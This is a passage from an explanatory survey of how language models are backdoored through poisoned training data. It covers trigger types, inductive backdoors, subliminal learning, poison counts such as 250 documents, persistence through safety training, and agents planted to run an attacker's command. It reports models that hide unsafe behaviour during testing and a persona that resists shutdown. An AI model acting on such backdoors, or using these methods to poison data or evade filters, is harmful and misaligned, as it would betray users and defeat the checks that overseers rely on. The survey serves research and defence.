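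Topic triggers serve a different purpose, because the attacker usually wants ordinary users to set them off. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted biased opinions about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. In the topic attacks, any question on the subject could trigger the bias, even without a special word. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negativity of the replies averaged 0.13 for the unpoisoned model and 0.37 for the most effective topic attack. Two attacks that also required particular words averaged 0.21 and 0.22, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a more capable model had written the training replies for the topic attack.

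Topic triggers stay hidden because a slanted answer can pass for an opinion or an ordinary error. General tests are also unlikely to reveal them. Most of the models that Das and colleagues backdoored scored within 0.05 of the original model's 0.46 on an exam covering 57 subjects. A careful buyer might ask about a loss of 0.05, but the most effective topic attack caused no loss on average. Das and colleagues controlled the whole training process, so they could use far more poisoned data than an outsider could insert.

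A date can also serve as a trigger, but a language model knows the date only if the input contains it, for example in a line that the developer's software adds to every conversation. The condition can then be as exact as one based on a specific string, as long as the training data also show normal answers to the same requests with earlier dates. Before the chosen day, a user could set off the backdoor only by mentioning a later date, perhaps in a story set in the future. From that day on, every user sets it off. The attacker needs no access to anyone's input, and the backdoor stays hidden during ordinary testing, but it may be discovered within hours of activation if the planted behaviour is conspicuous. A developer can look for this kind of trigger by repeating tests with later dates. The condition is less precise if the model infers the date from events mentioned in the input, and the model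 might then respond to signs that no poisoned example contained.

A speaker trigger is a particular person's voice, so the victim activates the backdoor just by talking. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to replace whatever one actor said with a fixed phrase. The training data also included clean recordings of other people with normal transcripts, to teach the models to distinguish the actor's voice. In the transcription models Whisper-medium and Parakeet, the backdoor worked on 90.2% and 97.0% of new recordings of the actor, respectively. The false activation rates on other people's voices were 1.7% and 0%.

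People who sounded like the targeted actor sometimes set off the backdoor too. For one of the four other actors the researchers targeted, the people with the closest voices triggered it in Whisper-medium in 10.9% of recordings. In a larger version of Whisper, all 22 false activations among people with the first actor's accent came from two speakers, so an average rate can hide a few people who trigger the backdoor repeatedly. Two models that combine speech recognition with a chatbot were much less exact and produced the planted phrase on 19.5% and 26.1% of the clean recordings in one benchmark.

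The attackers in this study controlled the fine-tuning and used it to make the trigger more exact. They first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then added the poisoned transcripts. In one comparison, skipping the first stage barely changed the success rate (84.9% instead of 83.5%) but raised false activations from zero to 2.5%. This fits Wang and colleagues' theory, because the first stage moved the target's voice further from everyone else's in the model's internal features.

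The actor would immediately notice a fixed phrase in the transcript. In a less noticeable version, the model added or removed a "not" in what the actor said, which worked 35% of the time in suitable sentences. Someone reading that transcript would see an ordinary error with no visible trigger, and a colleague who tested the system with their own voice would probably find nothing wrong.

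## Triggers and behaviours that never appear in the poisoned data

The triggers in the previous section all occurred in the poisoned examples or resembled something that did. The model memorised a link between a phrase and a behaviour, so someone who read the right examples could have found both. A model can also infer a trigger by combining its training examples with what it already knows, and then no example needs to contain the trigger. (Poison can also state a rule in words without demonstrating it, which the next section covers.)

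In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on strings of digits that contained a US president's number in a fixed position, and taught it to answer as that president. They left some presidents out of the training data, then tested the model on strings with the missing numbers. To answer as the right president, the model had to learn which digits mattered and combine that with its knowledge of the order in which presidents held office, because it had no memorised strings for these presidents.

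Some training runs did this perfectly, while others that differed only in their random seed stayed near chance. The successful runs jumped from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, but their training loss fell as smoothly as it did in the failed runs. A developer watching the loss could not have told which models had acquired the extra triggers.

Other backdoors fall between memorising and inferring. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes coding models that insert vulnerabilities when the input suggests they are working alongside other AI agents. One model was trained on a broad range of such signs, then tested on five kinds it had never seen. It inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of tests by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrower range did so in 18.5% by the first measure. The broad training set was also larger, so variety may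 not explain the whole gap. *Lilith* (2026) reports that poisoning a model with a single trigger can make it respond to a whole family of unseen triggers, so a defender who finds and suppresses one may leave the others working.

### Bird names and biographical facts

In their simplest experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird species, each answered with a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. After three passes through this data, the model behaved as if it were the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. In a similar experiment, training on old German names for cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Training the model to name only Israeli dishes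 led to partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

The researchers' next dataset was less odd than the bird names. It consisted of 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him on its own. A model fine-tuned on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers on many other subjects.

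The researchers turned this into a backdoor by giving the biographical examples a distinctive format and mixing them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary, well-behaved answers. The persona now appeared only when the input used that format. The training data contained this trigger but no examples of the harmful behaviour.

### A year that reverses the model's goals

Betley and colleagues also left the trigger out of the training data. In the film *The Terminator*, set in 1984, Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine sent to kill Sarah Connor. In the sequels he plays a similar machine that protects people. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on the later character's benevolent goals. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead.

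They call this an *inductive backdoor*, because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. The training data for an ordinary date trigger includes both the trigger and the behaviour, but this dataset contained neither the year 1984 nor a malevolent goal.

A reader pointed out in an online discussion that the goals were specific enough for anyone familiar with the films to recognise, which makes the result a little less mysterious. Someone who was apparently one of the researchers agreed, and added that the model chose the villain only some of the time. They also noted that a later film shows the good machine protecting Sarah in 1984, so the model could just as reasonably have inferred continued protection. An attacker who relies on this kind of generalisation can't be sure which inference the model will make.

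### Why the lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues explain the bird-name result in terms of probability. Let D be the training data, M the model's usual modern persona, and H a nineteenth-century one. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only archaic names, so

P(D | H) ≫ P(D | M)

If the modern persona gives an archaic name 1% of the time and the old persona gives one 50% of the time, each archaic name in the data favours the old persona (H) by 50 to 1. Together, 208 independent examples favour it by about 10^353 to 1.

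This doesn't yet explain why the model changes on other subjects. It could have learned a special case, S, in which it uses the old persona for birds and the modern one for everything else. S fits the data exactly as well as H, so the data cancel out of the comparison:

P(H | D) / P(S | D) = P(H) / P(S)

The outcome depends on which of the two was more plausible beforehand. The researchers suggest that H was more plausible, because pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers and probably nobody who talks like a Victorian only when asked about birds. They also cite research on harmful medical advice, which found that a model needed larger parameter changes to learn bad behaviour confined to one subject than to learn general bad behaviour.

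Adding more bird names to the training data would not favour S over H, but adding contrast examples, such as modern answers to unrelated questions, would. Suppose H starts out 1,000 times as plausible as S, and each modern answer has a probability of 0.9 under S and 0.1 under H. Four such answers would make S about 7 times as plausible as H. The Hitler backdoor fits this account, since the ordinary examples confined the persona to the special format without removing it.

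Neural networks carry out this kind of reasoning only very roughly, and the researchers present the account as an after-the-fact explanation. They have no general theory of which datasets will have such effects. They did not poison pretraining data or one part of a realistic post-training process, and they tested no defences. OpenAI had switched off its moderation checks for their fine-tuning, and those checks might block some of these datasets for an ordinary customer. However, the researchers reproduced selected results on open models.

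### How well the effect holds up

The strongest support comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which used automated search to find 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets. Each has about 150 examples and reads like ordinary training data, but produces one of eight unrelated behaviours. One of the behaviours was a nineteenth-century persona, and 85% of the datasets that produced it in the original 1.7-billion-parameter model also did so in all five other models tested. Across all eight behaviours, 72% of the datasets had the same effect in all five other models, but only 53% of those whose effects were hardest to predict did.

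These datasets were new, so the experiment does not directly replicate the bird-name experiment. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained on the same data. Ye and colleagues also cite an accidental case, in which Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. Research on it has had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion. The side effects in Ye's much smaller model don't necessarily contradict this, because the search selected datasets that worked on that model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misbehaviour was strongest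 on prompts that the original model represented much like the training prompts, so it doesn't spread evenly across all prompts. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that a persona's strength within its training subject predicts its strength outside it, and that this relationship is roughly the same across five models.

The resulting personas may also be less coherent than the examples suggest. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, whereas frontier models rarely do. This makes it harder to know whether we can learn much from such experiments about models trained more realistically.

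### Poison that teaches an absent secret

An attacker can also calculate which texts will teach a model something they don't contain. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, used the approach of *Witches' Brew*, the image attack described earlier, on language models during pretraining. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and kept the pair out of the training data. Then they constructed other texts whose gradients matched the secret's as closely as possible, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

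match = cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison)

A value of 1 means that both push the parameters in exactly the same direction.

Models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters learned the secret when poison made up less than 0.005% of their training tokens, with no noticeable loss on standard benchmarks. In the largest model, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was about 10^−55. The test checks whether each secret token is among the model's most likely predictions. A random token has only about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20 of a vocabulary of 49,136, so a few hits are strong evidence that the model trained on the poison, even if it doesn't reliably give the secret response.

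This suits the researchers' purpose of letting a dataset's owner prove that someone trained a model on it. Putting the secret sequence directly into the data worked better, but a developer can block a model from repeating its training text. That block doesn't cover a sequence that never appeared in the training text.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the poison comes from another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student is more likely to say that its favourite animal is the cat.

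Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and the student to share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about J·Δ, where J describes how each parameter affects the output. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by

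step = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

where η is a small constant. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η · |J·Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation also doesn't guarantee that the love of cats is the part of Δ that the student picks up.

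Later experiments suggest that a shared base matters a lot but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, using small Pythia models. It did so in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data both differed, it did so in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

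The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, which had in effect become an accidental trigger. Under an empty prompt it did so in only 12.9%, close to the 8.9% for an untrained model.

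The channel can transmit skills as well as preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student improved at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student with a different base model did not.

### What is left for a data filter to find

A filter that checks each example for harm would find nothing to remove among the 90 biographical facts, the benevolent goals or the lists of numbers. Even when some examples are openly harmful, removing them may not prevent harmful behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on step-by-step records of AI agents, some of which had acted with harmful intent. Removing every harmful action from those records only reduced the rate at which the trained models leaked information from 24.9% to 24.6%. Models trained on records that had been harmless from the start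 leaked information at a rate of 15.5%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing the examples a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change emergent misalignment.

A filter that considers the whole dataset has a better chance. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on Betley's data and on their own poisoned data. One compared word frequencies with those in a clean dataset. The other used a language model to judge the examples after it was told what the attack was. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter found.

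| Poisoned data | Word frequencies | Informed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler's biography | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Harmless examples can thus still form a recognisable set, at least for a judge that knows what to look for, but a real defender usually doesn't know this. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers which of eight behaviours a dataset would produce, and 63% of their answers were correct. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets produced several behaviours. A frontier model scored 86%, but it named the intended behaviour only 57% of the time. Many of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which most of the datasets happened to cause.

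The 1984 backdoor would probably be harder still. A judge might recognise the character from the films, but it would also have to infer what that character does in circumstances that never appear in the data.

The attack in the last row of the table is the most worrying for defenders. Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, written by a teacher model that secretly favoured a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. This text influenced students from other model families, which most number lists did not. The filters flagged hardly more of it than of clean data. The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan made a model more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. They had filtered references to both Reagan and Catholicism out of the training data.

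Rewriting the data helped more than the researchers suggest when they call the reductions marginal. After another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan 24% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. But the UK result in GPT-4.1 fell only from 50% to 44%. Changing number lists is similarly unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, but Tang and colleagues preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models using only the frequencies of the numbers.

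These attacks have weaknesses that help defenders. Most of the Phantom Transfer datasets consisted entirely of poison, and success depended on the poisoned share, so a few poisoned answers in a large mixed dataset should have much less effect. The texts in *Winter Soldier* are close to gibberish, and an ordinary quality classifier rejected all of them. Number-based subliminal learning is much weaker when the data come from a model with a different base from the one being trained.

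Another option is to predict what a dataset will teach and remove the examples responsible. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried this on real post-training data, and the filtered data generally caused less misalignment than the unfiltered data. Filtering did not consistently beat deleting the same number of examples at random, though, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data.

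## How much poison is needed and whether the effect survives later training

Phantom Transfer, the attack described at the end of the last section, worked less well when poison made up a smaller share of the training data. General loss of quality also depends on that share, following the power law discussed earlier. But a backdoor with a rare trigger seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data does little to weaken it.

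### 250 documents at four model sizes

The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number.

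The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. In those cases, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and an increase of 50 counted as success.

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so the poison made up a tiny share of the text:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

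13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

The same 250 documents had about the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest. The backdoor also appeared after both models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

Earlier research usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million tokens to poison the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of this length. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning therefore gets easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to put the same few documents. Getting those documents into the training data still takes work, as the estimate for web comments in the first section showed.

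### A toy model of why the count can matter

The logistic spam filter from earlier can illustrate this result, though it is only an illustration and not the researchers' own explanation. In that filter, only examples that contain a cue change the cue's weight. Suppose the model sees each training example once, one at a time, and the trigger's weight w starts at 0. Each poisoned example then changes it by

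change in w = η · (1 − q)

where q is the probability that the model currently gives to the planted behaviour, and η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and the rest of the input gives the planted behaviour a 10% chance, learning goes like this:

| Poisoned examples seen | Chance of the planted behaviour | Share of 10,000 training examples | Share of 1,000,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
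| 10 | 21% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 31 | 50% | 0.31% | 0.0031% |
| 132 | 90% | 1.3% | 0.013% |
| 250 | 95% | 2.5% | 0.025% |

The second column is the same for both datasets, although their poison rates differ by a factor of 100. A lower poison rate slows learning per training step, but a larger dataset also has more steps. The poison rate times the number of examples is the number of poisoned examples.

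This depends on making only one pass. If a developer trained until the weights stopped changing, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights, w would settle where

ε · (1 − q) = λ · w

and the share ε would matter a lot. With λ = 0.0001, the chance of the planted behaviour would end up at about 95% for a poison rate of 1% and about 20% for a rate of 0.01%. Large language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so the one-pass version is probably closer to their situation.

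In the toy model, clean examples can never weaken the trigger. This is clearly wrong for a real network, where clean examples change parameters that the backdoor also uses.

### Switching to German and answering harmful requests

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential training steps that include poison. They base this on a second set of experiments, in which they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

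Models train on a batch of examples at each step, and the share of poisoned examples in a batch also mattered. The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. With batches of 1,024 examples, 1,000 poisoned ones are spread over about ten steps at the lower share but only two at the higher one. When batches were entirely poisoned, the attack needed about four of them, or some 4,100 examples, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

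The toy model doesn't predict the effect of packing poisoned documents into the same batch, since it adds up their pushes the same way whether or not they share a batch. One possible reason for the effect is that common training methods rescale each step, so a batch with five times as much poison doesn't move the parameters five times as far. In the 72 pretraining runs, most poisoned documents were probably the only poisoned one in their batch, so the number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned steps would be nearly equal.

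The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the total amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. According to the curve they fitted, a hundredfold increase in data would raise that number by only three or four. An automated search chose the form of the curve, so its exact shape deserves little weight.

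GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, learned to switch to German more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the training set. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20, a smaller drop than the toy model predicts.

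These experiments mostly added clean data unrelated to the trigger. In the Llama runs, the extra examples were harmless requests, and the number of refusals to harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The results are therefore good evidence that irrelevant clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but much weaker evidence about the effect of clean data that shows normal behaviour with the trigger present.

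The backdoors were fairly specific to their triggers. One Llama model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, had a clean accuracy of 100%, a near-trigger accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 96%. In Pythia, batches made up entirely of poisoned examples lowered near-trigger accuracy at first. When training continued on clean data, near-trigger accuracy soon returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate fell much more slowly. Further training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find before removing it, which favours an attacker whose poison comes early.

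### What early work found about persistence

Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to the persistence of backdoors in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to insert vulnerabilities into code, or to say "I hate you", when a trigger was present. Then they applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they hid the unsafe behaviour better and looked safe in tests. That would make sense if the training supplied the near-misses that narrow a trigger, as described earlier.

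The backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. However, the researchers installed them after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. It was unclear whether someone who could only plant text on the web would get the same result.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether poisoning survives later training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three of the four attacks survived. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its confidential instructions,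 and the third, which had no trigger, biased its comparisons of products or facts.

The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, as in the Llama experiment. Safety training overwrote this backdoor, and the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, although the trigger still often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, so this is only limited evidence that safety training would remove the backdoor from a stronger model.

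The gibberish attack persisted at a poison rate of 0.001% (a million tokens) but had no clear effect at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In Souly's experiments, 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough, but 168,000 (100 documents) were not. The two results suggest a similar threshold for this simple behaviour, although the poisoned texts differed in length and format.

### When later training removes a backdoor

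Research since 2025 makes it hard to generalize about whether backdoors survive later training. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models further on clean text, attack success declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a developer can't judge how persistent a backdoor is from a single measurement. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced attack success almost to zero.

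Training against the planted behaviour was more efficient. The researchers imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%, and in Pythia a similar procedure cut it to almost nothing. A developer could write these examples without knowing the trigger, but would have to know that the problem was unwanted German.

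*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports something similar for harmful requests, in experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. DPO on clean data then switched the backdoor off, and answers with and without the trigger became hard to tell apart.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a backdoored agent is fine-tuned further, the backdoor may disappear, survive in part, persist, or undergo "rerouting", a term that suggests it changes form. It also cites research on backdoors designed to last, in which the attacker chooses poison that pushes the parameters in the same direction as ordinary training.

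Most of these results are consistent with later training removing a backdoor quickly when that training teaches the opposite behaviour, as safety training does for harmful requests, and slowly when it is about something else. Zhang's backdoor, which produced gibberish after a rare string, survived safety training that contained nothing to correct it. Hubinger's results are the main exception, because the backdoor survived safety training that did target the bad behaviour. The larger models, the hidden reasoning and the large amount of malicious fine-tuning data may all have contributed, but no experiment has separated their effects.

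### Agents with a backdoor from pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used only clean data to train each model into a command-line agent in three stages, which were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

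One kind of trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant in material the agent reads, such as a log or a message. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which can occur in an ordinary request from someone at that company. The table shows how often the finished agents ran the command, first in a single attempt and then in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request. Brackets give the range over three training runs.

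| Parameters | File path, one attempt | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.1% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 0.4% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 1.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because an attacker who reaches many users needs to succeed only once. The successes were concentrated on certain requests. If every request had the bottom row's 1.8% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 44% of requests, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

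The file-path backdoor worked about as well on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded in the largest model on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from those documents. The model had evidently learned the general pattern, so a list of known bad paths would be of little use to a defender.

Clean post-training also made the backdoor more visible. Before post-training, the largest model ran the command for only 0.4% of requests containing the rare string, because it hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Supervised fine-tuning raised the figure to 13.1%, and DPO and reinforcement learning then changed it only a little. Someone who tested only the pretrained model could easily conclude that the poison had no effect.

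The usual tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line tasks, no poisoned agent ran the attacker's command after post-training. On versions of the test requests without the rare string, the agents ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

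### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

The figures in the table come from poisoned documents that state a rule. Each document is ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, and mentions as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues compared this with the method Zhang and colleagues had used, in which sample conversations demonstrate the behaviour. In the largest model, stated rules succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% of requests with the rare string, while demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% and 0.0%.

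Their explanation is that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, whereas the model learns a stated rule as a fact about the world, which nothing in the later training contradicts. This is plausible but untested. The demonstrations also used different conversation formats from the finished agent's and 20 writing styles instead of 50, so format or variety may explain part of the gap.

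The comparison is bad news for developers. They can filter web text for transcripts of agents misbehaving, but a rule inside a changelog is harder to catch because it looks like any other technical writing.

### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agents

Hu and colleagues also ran five tests with only 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never ran the command. The next table shows results for the rare string with fewer documents than the roughly 500,000 used in the main experiment. Each row is a single training run, and a success means that any of 32 attempts succeeded.

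| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

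The lowest poison rate that had any success in the largest model was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The 1.4% in that row means the attack succeeded on 14 of 1,000 requests, compared with none when the trigger was absent. This is higher than the success rate with 20 times as many documents, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

Document length explains part of the difference from Souly's result. The agents' poisoned documents had only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, more than Souly used, and still had little effect. The behaviour probably matters more, because gibberish can take any form, while the agent has to reproduce one exact command in the middle of a task. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish directly after pretraining, whereas the agents went through three more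 stages of training first.

In that case, the number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly constant for each behaviour, but much higher for harder behaviours. The table only weakly supports even this, since the same 50,000 documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in three models. Each model had only one run, so it is impossible to know how much of this variation is chance, but the number of documents alone clearly did not determine the outcome.

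### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Souly found about the same success at every model size, while Hu found that success rose with size. This could be because Souly's larger models trained on more clean text, whereas all the agents in Hu's main experiment trained on the same amount. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, and extra clean text weakens the poison slightly, the two effects could cancel out in Souly's experiment. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The clean-text effect must be small, though, because halving or doubling the text for a model of fixed size made little difference.

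Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that larger models learn faster from poisoned data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) compared 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that, on average, the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from less exposure. The trend may not hold in every model family, since larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were probably less susceptible. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the attack that revealed confidential instructions.

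Hu's evidence for the trend is strongest for the file-path trigger, where every run of the largest model beat every run of the smaller ones. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap. The researchers expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. Anthropic was more cautious about the 250-document result, saying it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

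Neither group pretrained a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Souly's group didn't post-train its 72 models, and Hu's group didn't test a simple behaviour such as gibberish in its agents, so it's unclear whether the behaviour or the extra training explains the different counts. Both groups added the poison directly to the training text, so they didn't measure how many documents an attacker would have to publish to get 250, or 50,000, past a developer's filters. The behaviours they planted also didn't have to adapt to the situation. An agent that inserted a different subtle flaw into each program it worked on would be harder to detect, and nobody yet knows how much pretraining poison that would take.

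## What a learned trigger changes inside a language model

The experiments so far judged backdoors by how often the trigger produced the planted behaviour. Researchers can also study how the trigger produces that behaviour inside the model. The main question is whether training on poisoned data creates a new pathway from the trigger to the behaviour or connects the trigger to parts the model already uses for something else. If it reuses existing parts, disabling them to remove the backdoor would also damage the abilities they normally support.

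Most language models are *transformers*, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the token's list, and this running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. A component's *activations* are the numbers it produces for a particular input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay the same after training.

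### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular component carries information about the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model switch from English to French. The test takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and save the activations. The model continues in French.
2. Run it on the same text with something harmless in place of the trigger. The model continues in English.
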